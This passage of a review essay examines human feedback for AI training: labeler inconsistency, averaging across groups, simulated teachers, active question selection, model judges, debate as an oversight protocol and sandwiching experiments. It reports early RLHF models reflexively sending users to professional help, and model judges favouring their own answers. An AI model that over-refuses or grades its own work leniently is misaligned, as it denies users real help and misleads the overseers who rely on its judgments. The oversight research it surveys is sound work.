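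These checks are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. Repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Companies could also let labelers say they have no preference. Lambert describes early work that used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so even labelers who saw no difference had to favour one answer. The researchers then used only the winning answer in each pair for training, and discarded how strong the preference was.

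### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two public datasets. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The PRISM researchers encouraged participants to discuss their values and controversial topics, and deliberately did not define a good answer. Participants scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the resulting number from 1 to 100.

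The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Participants were given a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a question about child trafficking as an example of 100, and they used their own values for everything in between. The researchers deliberately included many borderline prompts.

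Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people rated | Chatbot replies | Prompts |
| Pairs of similar items | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |

They also report that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, but many of these pairs may not have been equivalent. PRISM participants saw up to four models' replies to each opening prompt, and people have good reason to score different replies differently. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the table, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical replies, and in only 44 of those 65 did both replies come from the same model.

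The researchers read these 44 cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors such as not reading the reply, and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. This result follows partly from their method, because they considered the type of content when deciding whether a person could plausibly have had a preference. Since they selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, the results don't show what share of all labels are non-attitudes.

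PRISM's design also makes the 44 cases hard to interpret. After the first turn of a conversation, participants rated two replies from the same model, and short replies could easily be identical. Some of the cases may therefore be identical replies shown on the same screen, where a person might have rated one higher just to pick a winner. Those labels would still be bad, but they wouldn't show that opinions change over time.

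PluriHarms provides a better test of wording, though a small one. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In one pair, both prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems but used different technical language, and one participant rated them 100 and 0. Across the three pairs, a participant's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%.

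Whether the prompts were equivalent is debatable. In another pair, one prompt asked how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the other asked for detailed steps and omitted this condition. More than a fifth of participants scored these two prompts over 30 points apart, but the average scores were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3. Individual inconsistencies mostly cancelled out here, but not for the reactor prompts, where the averages differed by 15 points.

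### The effect on harm labels

The paper claims that removing inconsistent labelers flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but its detailed results support smaller numbers.

For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they would vary in a random set of that person's ratings:

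inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance in a random set of the same size

A ratio near 1 means that the theme is a poor predictor of how the person will rate a prompt. On average, the more consistent half of participants gave ratings 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half did. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

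The researchers then simulated panels of five people and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Drawing panels from only the more consistent half of participants, rather than from everyone, flipped the usual label for 17 of the 150 prompts. Drawing them from only the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The 18.6% seems to come from adding these together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Removing the less consistent half alone flips 11.3%. Some of those flips would probably happen after removing any half of the participants, because so many prompts were borderline. The share of flipped labels would likely be lower in a dataset with more clear-cut cases.

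The ratio may also penalize careful judgment. Suppose one person rates five prompts about self-harm from 20 to 90 by how dangerous each is, while another rates all five at 90 because they dislike the topic. The second person will usually have the lower ratio. The PluriHarms prompts deliberately range from mild to severe, so people who pay attention to severity should vary within a theme. This could partly explain why the "consistent" participants gave higher ratings, and it is a good reason not to discard the others based on this measure.

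There is decent evidence that some labels are unstable, but only weak evidence about how much this distorts training. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that many labeling tasks, particularly those with clear differences in quality, are likely to produce stable preferences. They leave open whether filtering or weighting labelers by consistency would improve a reward model. Both datasets use scores on a scale, while most training uses comparisons, which may be more stable.

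### Discretion and instructions

Buyl and colleagues studied how labelers choose when principles conflict. They took pairs of answers from two human-labeled datasets, Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF, and asked the language model GPT-4o which answer better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. At least two principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. In these pairs, labelers most often sided with principles such as rejecting conspiracy theories and avoiding racism and sexism, and least often with being helpful or obedient, but they didn't side with any principle every time.

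When GPT-4o judged that at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other, human labelers still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong because the labelers had never seen this list of principles and GPT-4o may have misjudged some of the answers. Two other language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose against GPT-4o's judgments in such cases in Anthropic's data 15.6% and 9.3% of the time. These models could decline to choose, an option that human preference datasets rarely offer.

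Detailed instructions leave less to the labeler's discretion, but they also change whose preference the label records. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) describe labeling as a mixture of survey research and content moderation. Like a survey, it collects and combines people's judgments, and as in content moderation, those judgments determine what the system may produce. They argue that, by survey standards, current practice does poorly at defining the population, measuring the intended concept and combining answers. Companies also tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, so consistent labels may mostly show that raters followed instructions.

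Even detailed instructions can't settle every case. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) notes that a principle such as "avoid harm" doesn't specify how to weigh it against other principles in borderline cases. Companies also influence this balance through the mix of training data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), early models told users to seek professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. The paper attributes this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

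### How much labelers agree

According to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), most major RLHF papers don't report how often labelers agreed. One exception is the InstructGPT paper, whose labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Labelers guessing at random would agree about half the time, so this is much better than chance but far from unanimous.

Averaging can make agreement look better than it is. OpenTrain summarizes a study of text and audio answers to 100 prompts, in which the average of about nine raters had a reliability of 0.80, where 1 would be perfect. A standard formula converts this to the reliability of a single rater:

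reliability of k raters = k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If the average of k = 9 raters has a reliability of 0.80, the reliability of a single rater, ρ, is about 0.31. The average of three raters would reach about 0.57. A company that buys one label per item therefore gets much noisier data than the nine-rater average.

Using experts should increase agreement when labelers disagree because they lack knowledge. An engineer, for example, can tell that two prompts about a reactor ask for the same thing. But expertise doesn't determine how to weigh safety against a user's freedom to ask. Kirk and colleagues found a similar divide in what people want from a chatbot. Most participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Ratings of whether a chatbot should reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied much more.

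In PluriHarms, people's demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Much of the rest could come from individual values, unstable answers or features the researchers didn't measure. Recruiting a demographically balanced panel is still sensible, but it won't necessarily capture the main differences in opinion.

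### What averaging does when groups disagree

In an invented example, two groups rate three answers to a worried patient. One answer gives direct advice, another tells the patient to see a doctor, and the third does some of both.

| | Direct advice | Both | See a doctor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 (60% of people) | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Group 2 (40% of people) | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 8 | 4 |

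The combined answer has the highest average and satisfies both groups. But if people compare two answers at a time and always choose the one they value more, direct advice beats each alternative by 60% to 40%. Because these comparisons record which answer each person prefers but not by how much, a reward model trained on them gives direct advice the highest score, even though 40% of people consider it worthless.

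Hesitation can help here by making people's choices less consistent when their preferences are weak. Suppose people choose the better answer 55% of the time when it leads by 2 points and 69% of the time when it leads by 8. The combined answer then beats direct advice in about 55% of comparisons, because Group 2 has a strong preference and so chooses more consistently.

Recent theoretical papers disagree about how well RLHF serves users whose preferences differ. Golz and colleagues showed in 2025 that the gap between RLHF and the best possible average outcome for such users can grow exponentially with a parameter that measures how decisively people choose. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, analyse a version that limits the size of the rewards and reach a more favourable view, calling RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Because this measure is an average,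 even a perfect score could hide a bad result for a minority.

PRISM has real examples of this. When Kirk and colleagues let 100 randomly chosen white Americans pick a model for everyone, the whole population did better on average than when a representative group of 100 picked, but non-white participants did worse. No model was a majority favourite either. When the most popular model was one of four options, participants chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

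### Modelling disagreement or asking better questions

If groups have different settled preferences, it makes sense to model them separately. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that modelling individual labelers recovers minority views that majority voting loses. Li, Mire and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individuals significantly improved predictions of their harm ratings, though the predictions were still far from perfect.

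A company could instead improve the question by replacing "Which answer is better?" with separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity, and letting labelers answer "unsure". If half of the labelers are judging accuracy and the other half tone, a personalized model would preserve a misunderstanding that a clearer question could remove. Changing the wording had only a limited effect in the delivery game, but participants already knew what everything was worth. Wording probably matters more when the question also has to define the goal.

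The right approach depends on the source of the disagreement, and a single round of labels often can't reveal it. Suppose 60% of labelers choose answer A over answer B:

| Source of the 60% | Share who give the same answer when asked again |
| --- | --- |
| 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B | 100% |
| 60% judge accuracy and choose A, while 40% judge tone and choose B | 100% |
| 20% firmly prefer A and everyone else guesses | 60% |
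| Everyone leans slightly towards A and chooses it 60% of the time | 52% |

A standard reward model gives A the same lead in all four cases. Repeating the comparison would quickly distinguish the first two cases from the last two, although telling 60% from 52% would take several hundred repeats. To tell the first two apart, the company could ask specifically about accuracy and see whether the disagreement disappears.

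It therefore seems best to start by showing labelers some items twice. If they contradict themselves, they may have few stable preferences to personalize for. If each labeler is consistent but they still disagree with one another after answering a more specific question, modelling the disagreement is more promising. With more specific questions, though, the company rather than the labelers has to decide how much accuracy and tone should each count, which is a value judgment.

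### Findings that survive a contested goal

Whether results from the older experiments apply depends partly on the labelers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles, in which labelers extend the designers' own judgment, provide independent evidence, or have the authority to decide. In the first role, a labeler with detailed instructions is much like someone in the delivery game who has passed the test on the rules. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labelers partly for their agreement with its researchers, which is reasonable for extending the researchers' judgment but would be a mistake if the aim were to learn what the public wants, because the selection removes people who disagree.

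Findings about learning a known goal should also carry over fairly well to requests where responses clearly differ in quality, such as when one summary contains an obvious error. Comparisons will likely keep their advantage over numerical scores too, since that advantage depends on how people use scales. But asking people to compare two equally good greetings won't give them a preference between the two.

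Results about how much data a system needs are less likely to transfer. In the delivery game, about 180 preferences were always enough to learn a near-optimal policy, because everyone judged by the same rewards. When labelers disagree about the goal, more labels give a more precise estimate of the 60–40 split but don't show which answer is right.

Even if the finding that people judge decisions by regret holds for each labeler, the labelers may not share a goal. Someone who thinks a helpful answer should comfort the user will see a blunt correction as a mistake, while someone who values accuracy may see it as the best possible answer. A regret model fitted to both sets of labels would treat them as noisy judgments of one reward function, and collecting more labels from the same two people would not fix this.

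## Simulated teachers and model judges in place of people

Researchers can avoid unstable or conflicting preferences by leaving people out of the experiment. Many studies of "human" feedback use a program that picks whichever clip has the higher true score, as Christiano and colleagues did when they compared choices with scores. In research on language models, another language model often takes the person's place. These stand-ins make experiments cheap, but the results apply to people only if the method performs similarly when the feedback contains human mistakes.

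### Programs that know the true reward

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) is a typical recent example. Its online experiments compare five methods on six simulated robot tasks, with five runs of each method on each task, for a total of 150 training runs. A program generated all the feedback from the tasks' reward functions. Few research groups could afford to hire people to give feedback for that many runs.

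A program that always picks the higher score is more reliable than any person. The *B-Pref* benchmark (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) therefore includes six simulated teachers, one perfect and five with a single flaw each.

| Teacher | How it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Oracle | Always chooses the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses by the logistic formula, so it errs more often when the totals are close |
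| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, at random |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips score below a threshold |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip, with each step counting 10% less than the one after it |

The Stochastic teacher, unlike the Mistake teacher, makes more errors when two clips have similar scores. It chooses the better clip 88% of the time if the scores are 12 and 10, but only 52% of the time if they are 10.1 and 10. The Mistake teacher is right 90% of the time in both cases.

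Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, which learned fairly efficiently from correct labels but often did badly with the two teachers that gave wrong ones. On Quadruped, a hard task with a simulated four-legged robot, a teacher that could skip questions or declare ties was more useful than the Oracle. This result weakly supports letting human labelers say they have no preference.

Researchers still use these error types. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, adapts all five to a setting where users label single clips as good or bad. But the five types cover a narrow range of the ways people judge. Every B-Pref teacher adds up the reward within the clip, although people in the delivery game judged more by regret. The teachers' standards also stay the same as the agent improves, while the people who trained virtual dogs changed theirs.

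When a simulated teacher errs at random, its wrong answers are also independent of one another, which makes them easy to correct. If it errs 10% of the time, the majority of five answers to the same question is right about 99% of the time. A person who has misunderstood the task will probably give the same wrong answer all five times.

### What synthetic feedback misses

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, described the main differences between synthetic and real human feedback. Most of their evidence came from survey research, because few people had measured these differences in reinforcement learning. They knew of no reinforcement learning study that had measured labeler fatigue, for example.

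Tired labelers may contradict themselves or start choosing the same option every time. If the questions come in a fixed order, the later ones get the worst labels. This could be a particular problem in RLHF, where the later clips come from a better-trained agent and may be harder to tell apart.

People also answer at uneven speeds. In one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a labeler departed from the usual schedule and disrupted the training run. Labelers can misunderstand the agent's task, and researchers have tried to prevent this with long guidelines, in-person sessions or a chat channel for questions.

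Disagreement can occur within one labeler, between labelers, or between labelers and researchers. The paper cites Ziegler and colleagues, whose freelance labelers agreed with the researchers 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summarization. Labelers chose among four texts, so random guessing would give 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time on a small subset, so the freelancers were not responsible for all of the disagreement.

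Kaufmann and colleagues still recommended synthetic feedback as a core part of testing, because it allows many cheap and consistent comparisons between methods, but they objected to using it alone. Their position seems right for claims about learning methods. For claims about people, such as how quickly they tire, a program can only reproduce its designer's assumptions.

### Choosing which questions to ask

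An agent produces far more behaviour than people can label, so they can compare only some pairs of clips. The simplest option is to pick pairs at random. A common alternative is to train several reward models on the same labels and have people compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. This should reduce the number of labels needed, because labelling a pair on which the predictions already agree adds little information.

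Asking about the cases the learner is least sure of works well with simulated teachers. On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found that asking about uncertain pairs beat random choice, even though the Equal teacher declared more of those pairs ties. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025), agents asked about the actions they were least sure of. Some of the simulated trainers were deliberately unreliable, but the agents learned faster in most of the tasks, which included Pac-Man and controlling blood glucose in simulated diabetes patients.

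Pairs that are hard for a reward model are often hard for real people too. In *S-EPOA* (2024), human labels matched the true reward less often as the clips' scores got closer, and according to the paper, choosing "informative" questions can make this worse. *CLARIFY* (2025) found the same pattern, and its labelers were more accurate when a program chose pairs that were easier to tell apart.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. The information in an answer, measured in bits, is

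information = H(chance of answer A) − H(chance that the teacher is right)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. Suppose the reward model is evenly split on one pair of nearly identical clips, and 90% sure about another pair that looks clearly different. A person judges the first pair correctly 60% of the time and the second 95% of the time.

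| | Nearly identical clips | Clearly different clips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect teacher | 1.00 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Person | 0.03 bits | 0.30 bits |

The first question is about twice as useful as the second when the teacher is perfect, but the second is about ten times as useful as the first when the teacher is a person. Researchers who relied on a simulation with the wrong error model would therefore choose the wrong question.

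The ideal question is one whose answer the reward model can't predict but a person can easily give. Some methods choose such questions by accounting for the chance of human error. In simulations for *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a method based on information gain led to fewer wrong answers than an older method, especially on early questions.

Some mismatches with the true reward may also not be errors. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots with each clip's true score displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the lower-scoring clip, because a high-scoring robot can look clumsy. B-Pref would count these answers as mistakes, although a company that wanted a graceful robot would not.

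### Whether the ranking of methods holds

Selecting questions for their expected information can still help when real people answer them. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), people ranked sets of six clips, and a program chose half of the sets at random and half for their expected information. The researchers then checked how well each learned reward function predicted ten further rankings. The sets chosen for information led to significantly faster learning among 24 people in a moon-landing game. Among 13 pairs of people who taught a robot arm, the advantage was mainly in the early stages. The study is good evidence that selection can help on small tasks, although it compared only one selection method with random choice.

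The results for language models are much less consistent. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. One selection method chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large predicted difference in quality. Models trained this way won about as often as models trained on the same number of randomly chosen labels, but each round took about 20 times as long.

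Selection did help in one respect. On a harmlessness task, the small model Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on general ability tests when it trained on random pairs, because some runs collapsed, but it lost nothing when it trained on selected pairs. The differences were far smaller for the stronger models.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested more selection methods. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, a selection method chose two, and another language model judged them. The researchers used these comparisons to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows improvements over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

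| How the method chose pairs | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that might be the best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One probably good, one probably bad (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Asking about the most uncertain pair, which did best in B-Pref, was worse than choosing pairs at random when the comparisons were used for fine-tuning. It was slightly better than random for reward models, but the difference was just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treated as significant. The two methods that selected pairs with large gaps did much better. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these methods outperformed models trained on 60,000 random ones.

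That large saving may depend on the pool of answers. With 30 models of very different ability, a program can easily find one good answer and one bad one. Oh and colleagues also favoured large gaps between answers, but drew all the answers from the model they were training and found no saving.

Results also depend on the choice of model. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports that a rival selection method did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama-2, while its own method did best on both. *ActiveDPO* also argues that extra computing time matters little when people supply the labels. This is a fair reply to complaints about slow selection if the selection reduces the number of labels needed.

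The largest claimed reduction in labels comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which matched the results of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. The paper extrapolates that a million labels could match the results of a billion. But its system also added a small bonus to every training signal and updated its models as the labels arrived, while the comparison system learned from a fixed dataset. Choosing better questions may therefore account for only part of the tenfold reduction.

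The claim that choosing questions can save labels has held up reasonably well, but the ranking of methods has not. The method that wins in a simulated robot task may not beat random choice on a company's language model. Oh, Melikidze and their colleagues used models as judges, so their results leave out human error. Including it would probably strengthen the case for pairs with large gaps, which people should find easier to judge.

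### Model judges and debate

Language models can stand in for people in more complicated experiments, such as tests of debate. Debate is an oversight protocol, a procedure meant to help people judge outputs they could not reliably judge alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions.

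Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced the human judges with weaker language models, which allowed them to cover nine tasks with about 5 million model calls. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the adviser a side. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed on other tasks. Kenton and colleagues suggested that judging a debate may be unfamiliar to models trained mainly to answer questions, and proposed studies with human judges.

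Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned an adviser, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the adviser and both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words.

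The study collected 507 human judgments across five versions of the experiment. In the basic debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a person who always agreed with it would have scored 50%.

The improvement after debate is encouraging, but the final accuracy is still low. The percentages are consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68% for accuracy after the debate, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The final gap between debate and consultancy was about 9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8. Debate looks better if we compare the changes in accuracy, but the debate group started 10 points lower and so had more room to improve.

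In another version, people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They scored 58.4%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, which is possible, but the score was not significantly above chance. Pooling people's answers and weighting them by confidence looked more promising. This raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

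The model judges started from a very different position, because many of them already knew the answers:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

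To make the models more like the human judges, the researchers prompted them to hold either true or false general beliefs. Debate then significantly improved Gemini 2.5 Pro (50.3% to 60.1%) and GPT-4o (53.8% to 60.9%), but not Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. Debate did help some of the models, so the paper's title is too sweeping. The researchers also instructed these judges to keep an assigned perspective but revise it if the arguments were strong enough, which may have confused them.

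Adding more model judges did not substitute for adding people. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels with a mix of models and personas, but slightly lowered it in panels of copies of one model. Copies tend to make the same errors, so seven of them provide much less independent evidence than seven different labelers would.

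### When debate helps a model judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had more success with a different format in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second model, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

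In three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the proposer's defence. It made no significant difference in the other two. The improvement came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Rebuttals had no measurable effect, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with fewer turns.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's claims without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that, with only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

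Their results are compatible with those of Carro and colleagues. A critic that points to a specific input on which a program fails gives the judge something to test, whereas two debaters arguing about the history of aviation give the judge much less to check, and one of them has to defend a false statement. The claim that debate helps model judges is therefore too broad to be useful unless it specifies the task and the pair of models.

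### Models that prefer their own work

A model judge can also have a consistent bias. Zheng and colleagues (2023), cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that strong model judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time but had several systematic biases, including one towards their own answers.

A model judge may favor its own answers. None of B-Pref's simulated teachers has a bias like this, and collecting more labels would not remove it. Suppose a human answer is one point better than the model judge's own. An unbiased judge using the logistic formula would choose the human answer 73% of the time, but a model judge that adds two points to its own answers would choose it only 27% of the time.

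The bias matters less when both answers come from the same model, since the bonus applies to both and mostly cancels out. It matters more when a company uses the model to judge whether the model's own answers are better than those of human experts, because the company could miss a real shortfall. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A simple check is to have people judge some of the same pairs without knowing who wrote which answer.

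### When simulated participants match real ones

Replacing people sometimes makes little difference to the results. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) compared three types of question in a game about choosing mushrooms, with both simulated and real participants. The results from the 36 real people, 12 per question type, supported those from the simulation.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on feedback from programs and from people in seven robot datasets. The average score was 78.6 with programs and 75.5 with people. But in one dataset with a simulated walking robot, the score fell from 108.1 with programs to 90.8 with people, much more than variation between runs would explain. Similar averages can therefore hide a task where human feedback works considerably worse.

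Language models could in principle simulate some of what these programs leave out, including how tiring a task is. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to write emails, shop on a mock website or talk to an AI agent, and to rate their workload on a standard questionnaire. AI agents forecast the ratings, and came closest when they had a human persona and carried out the task themselves. But people and agents responded differently to the sources of the workload, such as a difficult task or an extra burden added to it. A company could use such forecasts to spot an exhausting labeling task, but they might not show whether to change the questions or the interface.

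Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that a model can stand in for human participants only if it reproduces their responses or the effects of an experiment, and still does so when researchers change the wording, the task design or the human population. Models often fail when the wording changes. In one study that Lin cites, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences.

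A model judge can start out about as accurate as people and still respond differently to a debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs started at 52.3% accuracy, close to that of the human judges who went on to question an adviser. After a debate, the model's accuracy was 50.8%, while people's had risen by 16 points. A researcher who had compared only the starting answers could have accepted the model as a reasonable substitute for people and concluded that debate doesn't work.

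## Feedback from people who cannot check the answer

Researchers proposed debate because people can't always check a model's answer. Most toy tasks avoid this problem, since the trainer can recognize good behaviour by watching. A Tetris trainer can see the gap that a bad move leaves, and anyone watching the delivery game can see the van hit a sheep. Knox and Stone's argument that people who can't fly a helicopter can still tell good flying from bad also depends on good behaviour being recognizable by sight.

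People who rate a frontier system's answers often cannot check them. Someone who asks a chatbot about contract law may not know whether a fluent answer applies the right rule. They can still click thumbs up, but the click records only that the answer looked right to them.

### Non-experts, a model and an answer key

Researchers cannot easily study how people oversee a system that knows more than any expert, because nobody could score the results. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than an ordinary person but less than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and experts then grade those results. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and doctors would then check it.

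Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version in which an answer key replaced the experts. They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists mostly of exam questions, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants could chat freely with an AI assistant. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it.

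| | MMLU | QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did about 10 percentage points better than the model alone on both tasks. This was encouraging, but the figures come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model. The exclusions make sense in a study of non-experts, but they removed the people the model was least likely to help.

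The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question, which is impossible when people supervise a model on questions without known answers. Participants don't seem to have learned much from this, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Overconfidence was a bigger problem. When the participants' combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues presented the chat as a simple baseline and did not expect it to be good enough for overseeing more capable systems.

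### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Participants in the 2022 study said they cross-examined the assistant by asking for individual facts before asking for an answer, or by turning each option into a separate true-or-false question. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts to see whether this questioning explained the good results.

On MMLU, longer conversations with the assistant led to worse answers. Participants took an average of 4.52 turns before giving a correct answer and 5.60 before giving a wrong one, and they did best when they asked the assistant nothing. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that Bowman's team also repeated the study with a stronger model and found a wider gap, with 3.61 turns before a correct answer and 5.80 before a wrong one.

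Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants followed a simple rule of giving their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. The transcripts don't prove this, because hard questions probably cause both longer conversations and more mistakes, even if questioning the model helps. The 399 answers in the original data also came from four people, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence. But the rule could produce the observed results even if participants had no skill at judging the model's arguments, as can be shown with invented numbers.

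Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. Alone, this person scores 40% + 60% × 0.25 = 55%. In the first column below, whether the model answers a question correctly is independent of whether the person knows the answer. In the second, the model correctly answers every question the person knows, but is no better on the other questions.

| | Knowledge differs | Model knows all that the person knows |
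| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's accuracy where the person knows the answer | 65% | 100% |
| Model's accuracy where the person doesn't | 65% | 65% |
| Person alone | 55% | 55% |
| Model alone | 65% | 79% |
| Person who answers if sure and otherwise defers | 79% | 79% |

In the first column the rule beats both the person and the model by a wide margin. In the second it adds nothing, because the person only ever overrules the model on questions that the model would have got right anyway. In general:

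gain over the model alone = k × (c − m)

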